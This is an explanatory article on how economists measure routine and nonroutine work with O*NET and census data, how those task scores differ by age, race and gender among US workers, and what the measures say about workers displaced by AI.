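# Routine and nonroutine work by age, race and gender, and which workers displaced by AI can retrain

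## What does it mean to measure automation by tasks, and why does "routine" matter?

Labour economists divide work into routine and nonroutine tasks. A task is a unit of work activity that produces output, such as adding up a column of figures or calming an angry customer. It is routine if it follows explicit rules that a programmer could write into software or an engineer could build into a machine. It is nonroutine if people can do it but cannot fully state the rules they follow. Economists developed this division around 2000 to explain how computers were affecting American wages and employment. They have since combined it with census data to describe the work of men and women, Black and white workers, and the young and the old. Advances in AI raise the questions of whether the same measures identify the people AI hurts and whether they help show which of those people could retrain for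 another job.

Measuring automation by tasks means treating a job as a bundle of tasks, and machines usually take over some of them before they take over all of them. Bank tellers are the standard example. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) points out that cash machines took over many of a teller's functions even though they could not verify a signature or make polite conversation while counting out change. Banks then had to decide what tellers would do with the time this freed.

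A job can keep its title while its tasks change. In 1976, the US Labor Department's guide to occupations described secretaries as people who mostly type, take shorthand and deal with callers. The 2000 edition described many of them as training new staff and doing research on the Internet. Counting secretaries would miss most of this change, which is the practical reason to count tasks.

### What a programmer can write down

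Autor and colleagues call a task routine if it can be fully written out as explicit instructions, because the computers of their day needed an instruction for every contingency. Watching the temperature on a steel finishing line is routine in this sense, and so is moving a windshield into place on an assembly line. Much ordinary work is nonroutine because the people who do it cannot explain how. On this point the researchers quote the philosopher Michael Polanyi: "We can know more than we can tell." Their examples of nonroutine tasks were driving through city traffic and reading the scrawl on a personal cheque. Machines now do both, having learned from examples instead of written rules, so whether AI fits the scheme is a separate question. A task can also be dull and frequent without being routine in this sense, as driving to work was for most people in 2003.

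Cheap computers then have two effects on workers. They replace people in routine tasks, and they make people more productive in nonroutine analytical and interpersonal ones. A lawyer with a fast bibliographic search does better legal research, and a manager with timely market figures makes better decisions. Economists call the first relation substitution and the second complementarity. The formal version fits on one line:

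Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) × L_N^β

Here Q is output, L_R is routine labour, C is computer capital, L_N is nonroutine labour, and β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of nonroutine work in production. The equation adds routine labour and computers together, so no employer will pay a person more for a routine task than a computer would cost to do the same amount. If the price of computing falls by 10 percent, the wage for a given amount of routine work falls by 10 percent too. Employers then buy more computing, which makes each hour of nonroutine work more productive and raises its relative pay. Workers who could do either kind of work about equally well switch to the nonroutine kind. The economy ends up using more routine input than before, but people supply less of it.

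The scheme has five types of task. The names below follow the later version by the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor. Autor and colleagues used slightly different names for some of the types.

| Task type | What the worker does | Example job | Predicted effect of computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytical | Solves new problems, forms and tests ideas | Engineer | Strong complement |
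| Nonroutine interpersonal | Persuades, manages, negotiates | Sales manager | Strong complement |
| Routine cognitive | Processes information by set rules | Bookkeeper | Substantial replacement |
| Routine manual | Repeats a fixed physical procedure | Assembly-line worker | Substantial replacement |
| Nonroutine physical | Adapts movement to changing surroundings | Hotel cleaner | Little of either |

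In each example job, one type of task dominates, but every occupation gets a score on all five types. A hotel cleaner who also fills in a checklist does some routine cognitive work. A task's type can also depend on the setting. A physical task that seems to require good eyesight and dexterity can often be automated in a controlled environment such as a factory.

### How well the argument fitted the data

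To test it, Autor and colleagues attached the Labor Department's descriptions of occupations to census and survey records of American workers from 1960 to 1998. They measured each type of task in percentiles of its 1960 distribution, which set the 1960 average at 50. Between 1970 and 1998 routine cognitive work fell by 8.7 points and routine manual work by 4.3. Nonroutine analytical work rose by 6.8 points and nonroutine interpersonal work by 11.5. Both kinds of routine work had been growing in the 1960s, before computers were common, so the timing of the decline roughly fits the spread of computers.

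As expected, more routine industries also tended to adopt computers more. An industry whose routine share of all task input was ten percentage points higher than another's in 1960 ranked, on average, 19 percentile points higher in computer use by 1997. The association is real but loose, as the routine share accounted for about a tenth of the variation across 140 industries.

The best-known result concerns college graduates, whose numbers and relative pay both rose from 1970 to 1998 as American employers' relative demand for them grew. Autor and colleagues report in their abstract that the task model can explain about 60 percent of that shift in demand, a figure often cited without its conditions. In their detailed calculation, the movement of workers between occupations that can be attributed to computers explains only 20 to 25 percent of the shift over the whole period. The share reaches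 60 to 90 percent for 1980 to 1998 when changes within occupations, like those in the secretary's job, are included. In the 2001 working-paper version, Autor and colleagues had put the share at 30 to 40 percent. They call the exercise illustrative because it treats the spread of computers as a cause, when firms were choosing computers and reorganising work at the same time. The direction of the effect looks solid, but its size depends a good deal on the method of calculation.

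Ten years later, Autor and Price (2013) extended the series to 2009 in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*. Routine work had kept falling, with the routine cognitive average dropping from 42.6 in 2000 to 39.5 in 2009. But nonroutine analytical work, which should have kept growing according to the theory, was 64.2 in 2000 and 63.9 in 2009. Autor and Price called this levelling-off a puzzle. After 2000, then, the claim that computers replace routine work held up better than the claim that they complement analytical work, so workers leaving routine jobs may not find analytical ones to move into.

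### Who does a task most cheaply

The 2003 model has two kinds of work and explains why graduates gained. It does not explain why employment grew at the top and bottom of the skill range while the middle shrank, a pattern economists call polarisation. *Skills, Tasks and Technologies* (Acemoglu and Autor 2010, published as a handbook chapter in 2011) presents a richer model, motivated partly by this pattern. In it, low-, middle- or high-skill workers or machines might do a given task.

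Each task goes to the worker or machine with the lowest cost per unit of work, which is the hourly cost divided by the amount of the task completed in an hour. Suppose a middle-skill clerk costs $30 an hour and processes 15 invoices in that time, or $2 an invoice. A low-skill worker who costs $18 an hour and processes six would cost $3 an invoice, as would a high-skill accountant who costs $60 an hour and processes 20. The clerk keeps the task if a machine costs $2.50 an invoice. If the machine's cost falls to 50 cents, it replaces the clerk, even though the clerk is as good at the work as before.

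Tasks can be ranked from simplest to most complex. Higher-skill workers have a greater advantage as tasks get harder, so low-skill workers do the simplest tasks, high-skill workers do the most complex, and middle-skill workers do those in between. If machines that can do some of the middle tasks get cheaper, the workers who did those tasks move into work that low-skill and high-skill people used to do. Middle-skill workers' pay then falls relative to both groups. Whether low-skill workers also lose ground to high-skill workers depends on which kind of work the displaced workers move into. If former clerks are better suited to working in a shop than in an accounting firm, for example, shop workers face most of the new competition.

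"Routine" and "middle-skill" became near-synonyms in this literature because, around 1980, the tasks with rules a programmer could write down happened to be in clerical and production jobs, which paid middling wages. The model doesn't require machines to become cheap at middle-skill tasks in particular. A machine that became cheap at complex tasks would displace different people under the same condition.

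### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

How much work is left for people depends on more than which tasks machines take over. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) separates three effects on the demand for labour, measured by the wage bill, which is the total employers pay their workers.

The displacement effect is the direct loss of work as machines take over tasks that people did. The productivity effect works in the opposite direction, because cheaper production increases output and employers then need more people for the tasks that machines still cannot do. New tasks also add to demand for workers. Computers took over some office work but also created work in database design, app development and computer security. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite their earlier estimate that about half of US employment growth from 1980 to 2015 came in occupations where job titles or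 tasks had changed.

The wage bill equals value added (roughly, sales minus bought-in materials and services) times labour's share of it. In the simplest version of the model, labour's share equals the share of tasks people do. In an industry with value added of $100 million where people do 60 percent of the tasks, workers earn $60 million. If machines take over another tenth of all tasks, labour's share drops to 50 percent. Workers as a group then get back to $60 million only if value added rises to $120 million or new tasks raise their share again. A technology that is barely cheaper than the people it replaces will not raise output nearly that much. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that mediocre automation can be worse for workers than brilliant automation, because it displaces people while adding little output.

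They also estimate that over the three decades before 2019, displacement in the United States sped up, new tasks arrived more slowly and productivity growth was weak. They estimate the split between displacement and new tasks indirectly, from changes in labour's share of each industry's income after allowing for other causes. The estimates also cover only total demand for labour, so a new job in database design counts even if nobody who lost a bookkeeping job could take it.

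### Exposure, job loss and retraining

Discussions of AI and work often treat three separate claims as one. If a 58-year-old bookkeeper's job is exposed to AI, then AI could do, or speed up, a large share of its tasks. The claim that she will lose the job is a prediction about her employer, and it depends on what the software costs, whether cheaper bookkeeping brings in more clients, and whether the firm finds other work for her. She is retrainable if, after losing the job and getting some training, she could move into a different one at comparable or better pay. That depends on her savings, her other skills, her age and which employers are hiring within reach of her home.

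The task model ranks work by how readily a machine could do it, so it bears directly on exposure but not on the other two. Acemoglu and Restrepo analyze the effect on the wage bill, but they do not determine how much of a fall in it comes from lower pay and how much from fewer jobs, or examine which workers lose their jobs.

The models are even less helpful on retraining, because they assume that workers can switch tasks without difficulty. In the 2003 version, every worker can do both routine and nonroutine work, with varying ability, and moves to whichever pays more. The 2010 version moves displaced middle-skill workers to their next-best tasks just as smoothly. Neither version includes training courses, months of job searching or workers running out of money. Autor and colleagues acknowledge the assumption, noting that if workers were tied to their tasks, cheaper computers would not lead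 anyone to change jobs.

They found a hint that moving from routine to nonroutine work is harder for some people. In industries that took up computers quickly, high-school graduates and people with some college clearly made this shift. Among high-school dropouts, the shift was weaker and statistically indistinguishable from zero. They suggested that dropouts may have had too little education and skill for employers to move them to other tasks, but they could not test this because their data compared industries at two dates and did not follow individual workers.

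## How are task scores built from O*NET and attached to workers in the American Community Survey?

The American Community Survey (ACS), a yearly sample of about one in a hundred US residents, records people's occupation, age, race and sex, but not the tasks they do at work. Researchers take the tasks from O*NET, the US Labor Department's database of occupations, which doesn't describe the people who do them. To compare groups, they use O*NET to score each occupation and then give everyone in the ACS the score of their occupation. All bookkeepers therefore get the same score, even if their tasks differ.

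In *The Distribution of Occupational Tasks in the United States*, Cole, Cowell and colleagues (2022) built task scores from O*NET and attached them to 13.2 million employed people aged 16 to 67 who answered the American Community Survey between 2005 and 2019. They split the results by combinations of age, race and gender, and their procedure involves most of the choices that researchers have to make in any such study.

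### Choosing the questions

O*NET's ratings come mostly from questionnaires. According to Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020), O*NET usually surveys 20 to 40 workers per occupation, while professional job analysts rate abilities and skills. Each work activity, such as analysing data, gets an importance rating from 1 to 5 and a level rating from 0 to 7, which is the level of the activity that workers say their current job needs. Questions about working conditions, which O*NET calls work context, use separate scales, often for frequency or time spent.

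Samples of this size leave a good deal of uncertainty. In an example from O*NET's *Data Dictionary* (2026), 28 medical laboratory technologists rated how much knowledge of law and government their job needs. Their average was 2.47, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.57 to 3.38, a range that covers about a quarter of the scale.

O*NET has no question about whether a job is routine in the economists' sense, so researchers have to pick questions that come close. Consoli, Marin and colleagues (2023), in *Routinization, within-occupation task changes and long-run employment dynamics*, count about 400 task-related variables in O*NET, compared with 44 in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, which O*NET replaced. Acemoglu and Autor chose the sixteen below, and *Explaining Differences in Routine and Nonroutine Work* (2019) describes the resulting indices as standard.

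| Task type | O*NET items |
|---|---|
| Nonroutine analytical | Analysing data or information; thinking creatively; interpreting information for others |
| Nonroutine interpersonal | Establishing and maintaining personal relationships; guiding, directing and motivating others; coaching and developing others |
| Routine cognitive | Importance of repeating the same tasks; importance of being exact or accurate; structured work |
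| Routine manual | Pace determined by speed of equipment; controlling machines and processes; time spent making repetitive motions |
| Nonroutine physical | Operating vehicles, mechanised devices or equipment; time spent using hands to handle objects, tools or controls; manual dexterity; spatial orientation |

Cole and colleagues use the same sixteen items, but where O*NET rates an item on both importance and level, they use level, while Acemoglu and Autor used importance. The choice can matter because analysing data, for example, might be equally important to a laboratory technician and a research chemist, but the chemist needs to do it at a higher level. Cole and colleagues argue that level is the better measure of how much of a task people do. That is debatable, because a task can demand a high level of skill and still take up only ten minutes a day.

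Cole and colleagues also list guiding others, coaching others and controlling machines as work context, and equipment pace as a work activity. According to the item codes in Acemoglu and Autor's appendix, the first three are work activities and equipment pace is work context. For the three work activities, this looks like a labeling slip, since the 0 to 7 range printed beside them is right. But Cole and colleagues also give equipment pace a 0 to 7 level scale, and O*NET has no level rating for it.

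A bigger worry is that the items may not measure routine cognitive work well. None of the three measures whether someone could write down the rules of the work. Being exact, for example, matters to surgeons as well as bookkeepers. Averaging the three items helps, since a surgeon's work is less repetitive than a bookkeeper's, but the score is still a proxy for the definition.

### From answers to one score per occupation

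Some O*NET items are rated out of five and others out of seven, so researchers put them on a common scale. They also reverse the item on structured work, because a high rating means that workers have more freedom to decide what they do. Acemoglu and Autor standardised each item to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one across employment. They then added up the items for each task type and standardised the total.

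Cole and colleagues convert scores to a weighted percentile rank from 0 to 10 within each year. A 7 for routine manual work means that the occupation ranks above occupations accounting for roughly 70 percent of employment. Ranks are easy to read and stop a few extreme occupations from dominating, but they don't preserve the distances between ratings. Two occupations with nearly identical ratings can be a point apart if many people work in the occupations between them.

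### Matching the codes

The next step is to match O*NET occupations to census occupations, which is awkward because the coding systems differ. Chief executives are 11-1011.00 in O*NET, 11-1011 in the federal Standard Occupational Classification (SOC), and 0010 in the census, according to the code list at Unionstats. But O*NET also has a separate code, 11-1011.03, for chief sustainability officers, whom the SOC counts as chief executives. The Bureau of Labor Statistics recommends discarding the extra code, because chief executives already have an exact match. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) instead describes averaging all the O*NET occupations that share a SOC code. This would give chief sustainability officers as much weight as all other chief executives combined. O*NET has no employment figures from which to calculate the right weights.

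Census codes are often broader than SOC codes. Code 0060, for example, covers both public relations managers and fundraising managers, which the SOC separates. Researchers can average the separate scores, weighted by employment figures from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but the combined score may describe neither job well. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* reports how much merged occupations differ on its own measure, the growth in an occupation's exposure to AI. The gap between the highest and lowest occupations within a merged code was typically 4.7 points. In the tenth of merged codes with the widest gaps, it was at least 15.7 points, more than the standard deviation of about 12 across all occupations.

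Some workers have no O*NET score because O*NET surveys only named occupations, while the SOC also has leftover categories such as "sales and related workers, all other". When the Bureau of Labor Statistics matched O*NET to its own 2019 list of 790 occupations, 698 had a one-to-one match, covering 87 percent of employment. Much of the mismatch came from a temporary changeover between versions of the SOC. Researchers have to fill such gaps with scores from similar occupations or drop the workers.

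Changes in the occupation codes also complicate comparisons over time. According to IPUMS's *Codes for Occupation SOC (OCCSOC) in the 2000 Census*, a reference page from the University of Minnesota's census data archive, the ACS used the 2000 SOC up to 2009, the 2010 version from 2010 to 2017, and the 2018 version since. A comparison of 2005 with 2019 therefore involves two different sets of codes. One solution is to map all the codes to a fixed set of broader occupations. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) sorts 974 O*NET codes and 12,374 codes from the older dictionary into 306 such occupations. Cole and colleagues instead restrict their comparison to occupations that appear in both years. This leaves out people in occupations that emerged or disappeared in between, whose tasks may well have changed the most.

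### Weighting workers and averaging by group

Once every worker has a score, Cole and colleagues weight each person by usual weekly hours times weeks worked in the past year. The survey records weeks in bands, so they use the midpoint of each band, which is 51 for the top band of 50 to 52 weeks. Someone who works all year gets a weight of 2,040 at 40 hours a week and 1,020 at 20 hours a week. A group's average score is therefore closer to an average over hours worked than an average over people.

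They calculate the average for each demographic cell, a group defined by age, race and gender together, such as Black women aged 58. With 52 single years of age, four racial or ethnic groups and two genders, there are 416 cells a year. (For a separate set of age profiles that pools all the years, they give the number of cells as 520, which those categories cannot produce.)

The example below uses invented numbers for three occupations, scored from 0 to 10, and two groups that divide their working hours differently among them. "Abstract" is the average of the nonroutine analytical and interpersonal scores.

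| Occupation (invented scores) | Routine cognitive | Routine manual | Nonroutine physical | Abstract | Group A's hours | Group B's hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | 9 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 50% | 10% |
| Machine operator | 3 | 9 | 4 | 2 | 10% | 50% |
| Manager | 4 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 40% | 40% |

Group A's routine cognitive average is 0.5 × 9 + 0.1 × 3 + 0.4 × 4 = 6.4. The same calculation for Group B gives 4.0. For routine manual work, the averages are 3.2 for Group A and 5.6 for Group B. The groups differ only in their mix of occupations. If Group A's bookkeepers did more repetitive work than Group B's, these averages would not show it.

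### One routine score or two

Many studies boil the scores down to a single number for each occupation, called routine task intensity (RTI). David Autor and David Dorn used the usual formula in *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs* (2013):

RTI = ln(R) − ln(M) − ln(A)

R is the occupation's routine score, M its nonroutine manual score and A its abstract score, and ln is the natural logarithm. The formula equals ln(R / (M × A)), so it measures routine work relative to the manual and abstract work in the job. An occupation that scores high on all three is not rated as especially routine.

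If R in the example is the average of the two routine scores, the bookkeeper's R is (9 + 3) / 2 = 6 and the bookkeeper's RTI is ln(6 / (2 × 4)), or −0.29. The machine operator also has an R of 6, and the same RTI, ln(6 / (4 × 2)). The manager's RTI is −1.67. Groups A and B both average −0.84, even though one is mostly office workers and the other spends half its hours on the factory floor. Accounting software threatens routine cognitive work, while industrial robots threaten routine manual work. Telling which of these technologies a group is exposed to requires separate routine cognitive and routine manual scores, which is how Cole and colleagues report them.

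RTI can also refer to different formulas. Consoli and colleagues add a routine cognitive item and a routine manual item, divide by the sum of a mathematics item and a language item, and take the logarithm. Their formula leaves out nonroutine physical work. If the abstract score in the example is used for both the mathematics and language items, the bookkeeper scores ln(12 / 8), or 0.41, and the machine operator scores ln(12 / 4), or 1.10, although the two tied under the usual formula.

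Deming (2015) measures how routine a job is by averaging two O*NET questions, on how automated the job is and how important it is to repeat the same activities. The first question is an odd choice for predicting automation because it partly measures what machines already do. When two studies disagree about how routine a group's work is, their formulas are worth comparing first.

### What the percentiles rank

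Cole and colleagues rank the cells against each other in each year and publish each cell's percentile, not averages like the 6.4 above. For a broader age band, such as 55 to 67, they take the median percentile of its single-year cells.

In 2019, White women aged 55 to 67 were at the 80th percentile for routine cognitive work. This means that the typical cell of White women in this age band had a higher average score than about 80 percent of the other cells, not that these women do more of this work than 80 percent of workers. Cole and colleagues do not mention weighting cells by size, so 67-year-old Asian men apparently count as much in the ranking as 40-year-old White women, who are far more numerous.

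The ranking also does not show how far apart the cells are. Suppose Group B's hours shifted until 49 percent were in bookkeeping, 11 percent in machine operation and 40 percent in management. Its routine cognitive average would rise from 4.0 to 6.34, almost level with Group A's 6.4, but it would still rank one place below.

The same thing happens with 416 cells. If their averages were spread evenly between 6.0 and 6.4, the 20th and 80th percentiles would be only 0.24 points apart. A group's average could change by that much if the group moved 4 percent of its hours from machine operation to bookkeeping. If the averages were spread evenly between 2 and 8, the same percentiles would be 3.6 points apart. Cole and colleagues publish the percentiles without the averages, so their results show which groups do more of a task but not how much more.

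Cole and colleagues redo the ranking every year, so a group can move up only if others move down. If routine work fell by half in every cell, no percentile would change. When they report that a task increased for a group, they mean that the group rose relative to the others. Deming (2017) instead assigns each cell its rank in the 1980 distribution, whatever the year, much as Autor and colleagues measured everything against 1960. This allows the whole workforce to move up or down.

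### Measuring change over time

A group's average can change because its members move to different occupations or because the occupations themselves change. A fixed-score comparison captures only the moves. It gives each occupation its score from a base year, 2005 for Cole and colleagues, and lets only the employment shares vary. An updated-score comparison uses new O*NET scores for the later year, so it includes both kinds of change. The difference between the two results is the change within occupations:

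Total change = Σ (s₁ − s₀) × x₀ + Σ s₁ × (x₁ − x₀)

Here s is an occupation's share of the group's hours, x is the occupation's score, 0 marks the earlier year and 1 the later, and Σ is the sum over all occupations. The term before the plus sign is the change from hours shifting between occupations, and the term after it is the change from scores shifting within occupations.

Suppose that Group A later has 40 percent of its hours in bookkeeping, 10 percent in machine operation and 50 percent in management. With the original scores, its routine cognitive average drops from 6.4 to 5.9. But suppose that the work has changed too. Software has taken over some of the bookkeepers' repetitive entries, cutting their score from 9 to 8, and new reporting rules have raised the managers' score from 4 to 6. With the updated scores, the average is 6.5. The average therefore falls by 0.5 under the fixed-score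 method and rises by 0.1 under the updated-score method, so the change within occupations is +0.6. This figure weights the changes in score by the group's later shares of hours, which is a convention. Weighted by the earlier shares, they would add up to only 0.3, and the other 0.3 would come from hours and scores changing together.

The same reversal can occur in real data. Cole and colleagues find that White women aged 16 to 24 rose from the 52nd to the 62nd percentile in routine cognitive work with updated scores, but fell from the 52nd to the 13th with fixed scores. They subtract the second change from the first and record a within-occupation change of +49. Because they subtract percentiles instead of averages, the 49 also depends on how every other cell moved, so it is a weak guide to how much the occupations of young White women changed. Cole and colleagues warn that looking at either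 part of the change alone can mislead.

Ignoring changes within occupations would be worse, judging by data from a longer period. Consoli and colleagues estimate that these changes accounted for 37 percent of the fall in routine task intensity between 1980 and 2010, and 67 percent of the fall during the 1990s. Their figures include the effect of new job titles within existing occupations, because they give every title in an occupation equal weight in each period.

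Updated task scores can only be as current as the O*NET ratings behind them, and O*NET updates those slowly. O*NET's *Appendix 4. Content Updates Since Release 4.0* lists between 78 and 100 occupations, out of roughly 900, with new work activity and work context ratings in each main yearly release from 25.0 to 30.0. At that pace, updating every occupation takes about ten years. An occupation's score can therefore stay the same while the work changes, then jump when new answers come in.

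The raters also changed. Consoli and colleagues explain that the scores in O*NET's 2002 release came from job analysts who used the old dictionary as a reference. By December 2006, 647 of 798 occupations had scores from surveys of people doing the job. Cole and colleagues' base year of 2005 falls during this switch, so some of the change they measure within occupations could be the difference between analysts' ratings in the early 2000s and workers' later ratings.

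O*NET gave its work activities new codes in May 2026, so researchers who use Acemoglu and Autor's original list now need a conversion table. O*NET's *What's New?* (2026) also announces that a future release will expand the work context questions from 57 to 81 and recommends new definitions for them. All three routine cognitive items are work context questions, so that release will create another break, and researchers who compare scores across it will have to check whether workers were still answering the same questions.

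## How do routine and nonroutine tasks differ by age, race and gender?

Among American workers nearing retirement, women rank higher than men for routine cognitive work, and White and Asian workers rank higher than Black and Hispanic workers for analytical work. The table gives Cole and colleagues' percentile ranks for 2019. They ranked demographic groups rather than individual workers, so a wide gap in rank can reflect a small difference in the work people do.

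| Workers aged 55–67 | Nonroutine analytical | Routine cognitive | Routine manual | Nonroutine physical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 84 | 5 | 53 | 67 |
| Black men | 34 | 39 | 76 | 78 |
| Asian men | 68 | 35 | 52 | 58 |
| Hispanic men | 33 | 21 | 84 | 88 |
| White women | 70 | 80 | 15 | 11 |
| Black women | 39 | 85 | 31 | 23 |
| Asian women | 57 | 79 | 30 | 26 |
| Hispanic women | 19 | 57 | 52 | 40 |

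All four groups of women rank above all four groups of men for routine cognitive work. The gap between women and men of the same race is widest among White workers, at 75 points. For both kinds of manual work, men rank above women of the same race. For analytical work, every White and Asian group ranks above every Black and Hispanic group. The same is true of nonroutine interpersonal work, which is not in the table and ranges from 86 for White men to 21 for Hispanic women.

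Averages by gender or race alone would hide many of these differences. Older men rank low for routine cognitive work overall, but among them Black men rank 34 points above White men. Hispanic women rank near the bottom for analytical work and near the middle for routine manual work, so their jobs differ considerably from those of White women.

Belbase and Chen (2019), in *How did computerization since the 1980s affect older workers?*, classified occupations as routine or nonroutine and counted the workers in each. Between 1979 and 2017, the share in routine occupations fell from 55.1 to 35.7 percent among workers aged 25 to 54, and from 53.5 to 38.0 percent among those aged 55 to 64. The two age groups are almost the same on this measure, but it combines office work with factory work and men with women, so differences between groups such as older White men and older Black women can cancel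 out in the average.

### How large the racial gaps are

*Task-Based Discrimination* (Hurst, Rubinstein and Shimizu, 2024) compares US-born Black and White men aged 25 to 54 from 1960 to 2018. It scores occupations in standard deviations from the average occupation, which shows the size of the gaps as well as their order. Its "abstract" score combines analytical and interpersonal work.

In 1960, Black men's occupations scored 0.25 standard deviations lower on abstract work than those of White men with the same age and education, and the gap was about the same in 2018. This average gap is small compared with the difference between civil engineers, who score 2.3, and mail carriers, who score −0.8, but it accompanies large differences in who gets certain jobs. For example, among men with college degrees, White men are still twice as likely as Black men to be engineers.

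The gap between Black and White men did close for work that involves dealing with customers and colleagues, falling from 0.21 standard deviations in 1960 to almost zero by 2018. Hurst and colleagues call this work contact tasks and treat it as a sign of how much discrimination Black men face. In 1960, 2 percent of Black male graduates worked in sales, compared with 12 percent of White male graduates. By 2018, the figure was roughly 10 percent for both.

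Hurst and colleagues also found almost no racial gap in manual work in any year, while Cole and colleagues report higher physical ranks for Black men, but the two studies measure different things. Hurst and colleagues score how much an occupation requires coordination of eye, hand and foot, and they compare men whose jobs are alike on the other tasks. If Black men do more physical work mainly because they do less abstract work, that comparison will remove most of the gap. Cole and colleagues don't make this adjustment, and their physical score also covers time spent handling objects and operating vehicles or equipment.

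### Paths across working life

Cole and colleagues pooled the surveys from 2005 to 2019 and drew a smoothed curve of each group's percentile rank from age 16 to 67. Young men and women do similar work apart from physical tasks, but their work soon diverges. White men reach about the 75th percentile for analytical work by age 40 and stay near it until retirement, while their rank for routine cognitive work falls from around the 50th percentile to the 1st.

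White women's rank in routine cognitive tasks rises with age, from about the 25th percentile to the 75th at around age 45 and the 90th in the early sixties. Their rank in analytical tasks rises until mid-career and then declines, as it does for every group except White men.

The analytical curves for Black and Hispanic workers level off much lower. Cole and colleagues put the plateau at about the 25th percentile for both men and women, although their ranks for single years are higher. In 2019, among workers aged 35 to 44, Black women were at the 58th percentile, Black men at the 52nd, Hispanic men at the 48th and Hispanic women at the 36th, all far below White men at the 89th.

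Asian men and women aged 25 to 44 had analytical ranks of 96 to 99 in 2019, and Asian men stayed ahead of White men until the oldest age band. Cole and colleagues' statement that White men do the most cognitively demanding work as they age is therefore true only from age 55.

Young men rank high in physical work, except for Asian men, who ranked at 60 for nonroutine physical work in 2019. White men under 25 ranked at 89, above Black men at 81. White men's rank then fell to 68 in the next age band and stayed between 63 and 67 after that, while Black men's never fell below 73 and Hispanic men's never fell below 84. White women's rank fell from 51 before age 25 to about 10 after 45.

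### What changed between 2005 and 2019

Among people aged 55 to 67, the biggest changes were in routine cognitive work. It rose 29 points for Black women, from 56 to 85, and 36 points for Hispanic women, from 21 to 57. (The text by Cole and colleagues swaps these two increases, but their table is clear.) For White women, it barely changed, from 81 to 80.

A gap also opened between younger White and Black women, but here it was because White women fell in the ranking. From 2005 to 2019, White women aged 35 to 44 fell from 82 to 54, while Black women of that age changed little, from 83 to 86. Asian women of that age fell even further, from 92 to 56. Falls like these also move other groups up the ranking.

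Some of the summary statements by Cole and colleagues go further than their numbers:

- They write that White men of all ages moved up in nonroutine cognitive work. White men's analytical and interpersonal ranks never rose by more than one point, and for those aged 25 to 34 the analytical rank fell by ten.
- They write that Black women of all ages had large increases in routine cognitive work. There was no change at 25 to 34 and a rise of three points at 35 to 44.
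- Their abstract describes a dramatic rise in routine manual work among all older workers except Asian men and women. Only White men had a big increase, of 14 points. The next largest was six, for Hispanic women.

They are also inconsistent about the cause of the changes. They write in the introduction that most of the variation over time came from occupations changing, not from workers moving between them, but in the decomposition section they call movement between occupations an important part of the change. They cite work by Enghin Atalay and co-authors for both statements. *The Evolution of Work in the United States* (Atalay, Phongthiengtham and colleagues, 2019) used job advertisements from 1950 to 2000 and found that a substantial share of the change in tasks happened within narrowly defined job titles.

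The decomposition mostly resolves the inconsistency by showing that the introduction is right about routine cognitive work but not about tasks in general. It covers eight groups, five age bands and five task types, for a total of 200 comparisons. Change within occupations is the larger part in 31 of the 40 comparisons for routine cognitive work, but in only 56 of the 160 for the other four task types. Movement between occupations is larger in 93 of those 160, and the rest are ties.

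The two groups with the biggest increases in rank also differ. For older Black women, 13 of the 29 points came from changes in the occupations themselves and 16 from a different mix of occupations. For older Hispanic women, 32 of the 36 points came from changes in the occupations themselves, because O*NET's ratings made their jobs look much more routine compared with other groups' jobs. Some of that could come from O*NET's switch from analysts' ratings to workers' own answers, which was under way in 2005.

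### Ageing or generation

Comparing a 60-year-old with a 30-year-old mixes how work changes as a person gets older with differences between generations, which had different schooling and started work when different jobs were open to them. Pooling the surveys does not separate the two, because the 60-year-olds in the data were born between about 1945 and 1959 and the 30-year-olds between about 1975 and 1989.

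Belbase and Chen report that 11.5 percent of workers aged 55 to 64 had a college degree in 1979, compared with 20.8 percent of those aged 25 to 54. By 2017, the figures were 31.8 and 38.9 percent. Older workers in 2017 were therefore much more likely to have a degree than older workers in 1979, so an age comparison from either year would be a poor guide to the other.

A partial remedy is to follow a generation from one survey to the next. People aged 55 to 67 in 2019 were 41 to 53 in 2005, so the 45-to-54 band in 2005 covers most of them. The table compares women's routine cognitive ranks this way. It lists the 2019 ranks twice, first using each occupation's 2005 score and then using updated scores.

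| Women's routine cognitive rank | Aged 55–67 in 2005 | Aged 45–54 in 2005 | Aged 55–67 in 2019, 2005 scores | Aged 55–67 in 2019, updated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 81 | 88 | 91 | 80 |
| Black | 56 | 74 | 72 | 85 |
| Asian | 76 | 87 | 74 | 79 |
| Hispanic | 21 | 45 | 25 | 57 |

For Black women, the 16 points from a different mix of occupations seem to reflect one generation replacing another. Women who already did more routine office work in middle age, with a rank of 74, grew older and replaced an earlier generation with a rank of 56. Their own rank barely changed when measured with the 2005 scores, so there is little sign here that Black women moved into routine jobs late in their careers.

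Hispanic women followed a different pattern. With the 2005 scores, their rank fell from 45 in middle age to 25, close to the previous generation's 21. This looks more like an effect of ageing, whether because they changed occupations or because they stopped working. The updated scores then raised their rank to 57.

White women's ranks do not fit the rising curve very well. The generation in the table fell from 88 to 80 with updated scores but rose slightly, to 91, with the 2005 scores. The fall therefore came from their occupations becoming less routine compared with other people's, not from the women leaving routine occupations. Younger White women moved down too. Those aged 25 to 34 in 2005 were at 77, and by 2019, when they were 39 to 48, the two age bands they fell into were at 54 and 68.

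Following one generation over time also changes how to interpret the 14-point rise in routine manual work among older White men. White men aged 45 to 54 in 2005 were at 61, and by 2019 roughly the same generation had fallen to 53, although Cole and colleagues describe these men as shifting into physical tasks. The rise appears only when they are compared with the men who were 55 to 67 in 2005, who were at 39.

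However, two of the age patterns also appear when the same generation is followed over time. White men aged 25 to 34 in 2005 were at 87 for analytical work, and the two age bands they had moved into by 2019 were at 89 and 88. Hispanic men of the same generation were at 93 for nonroutine physical work in 2005 and still at 90 or above in 2019. Following generations this way has limits, since the surveys sample different people each year and the comparison also reflects everything else that changed between 2005 and 2019.

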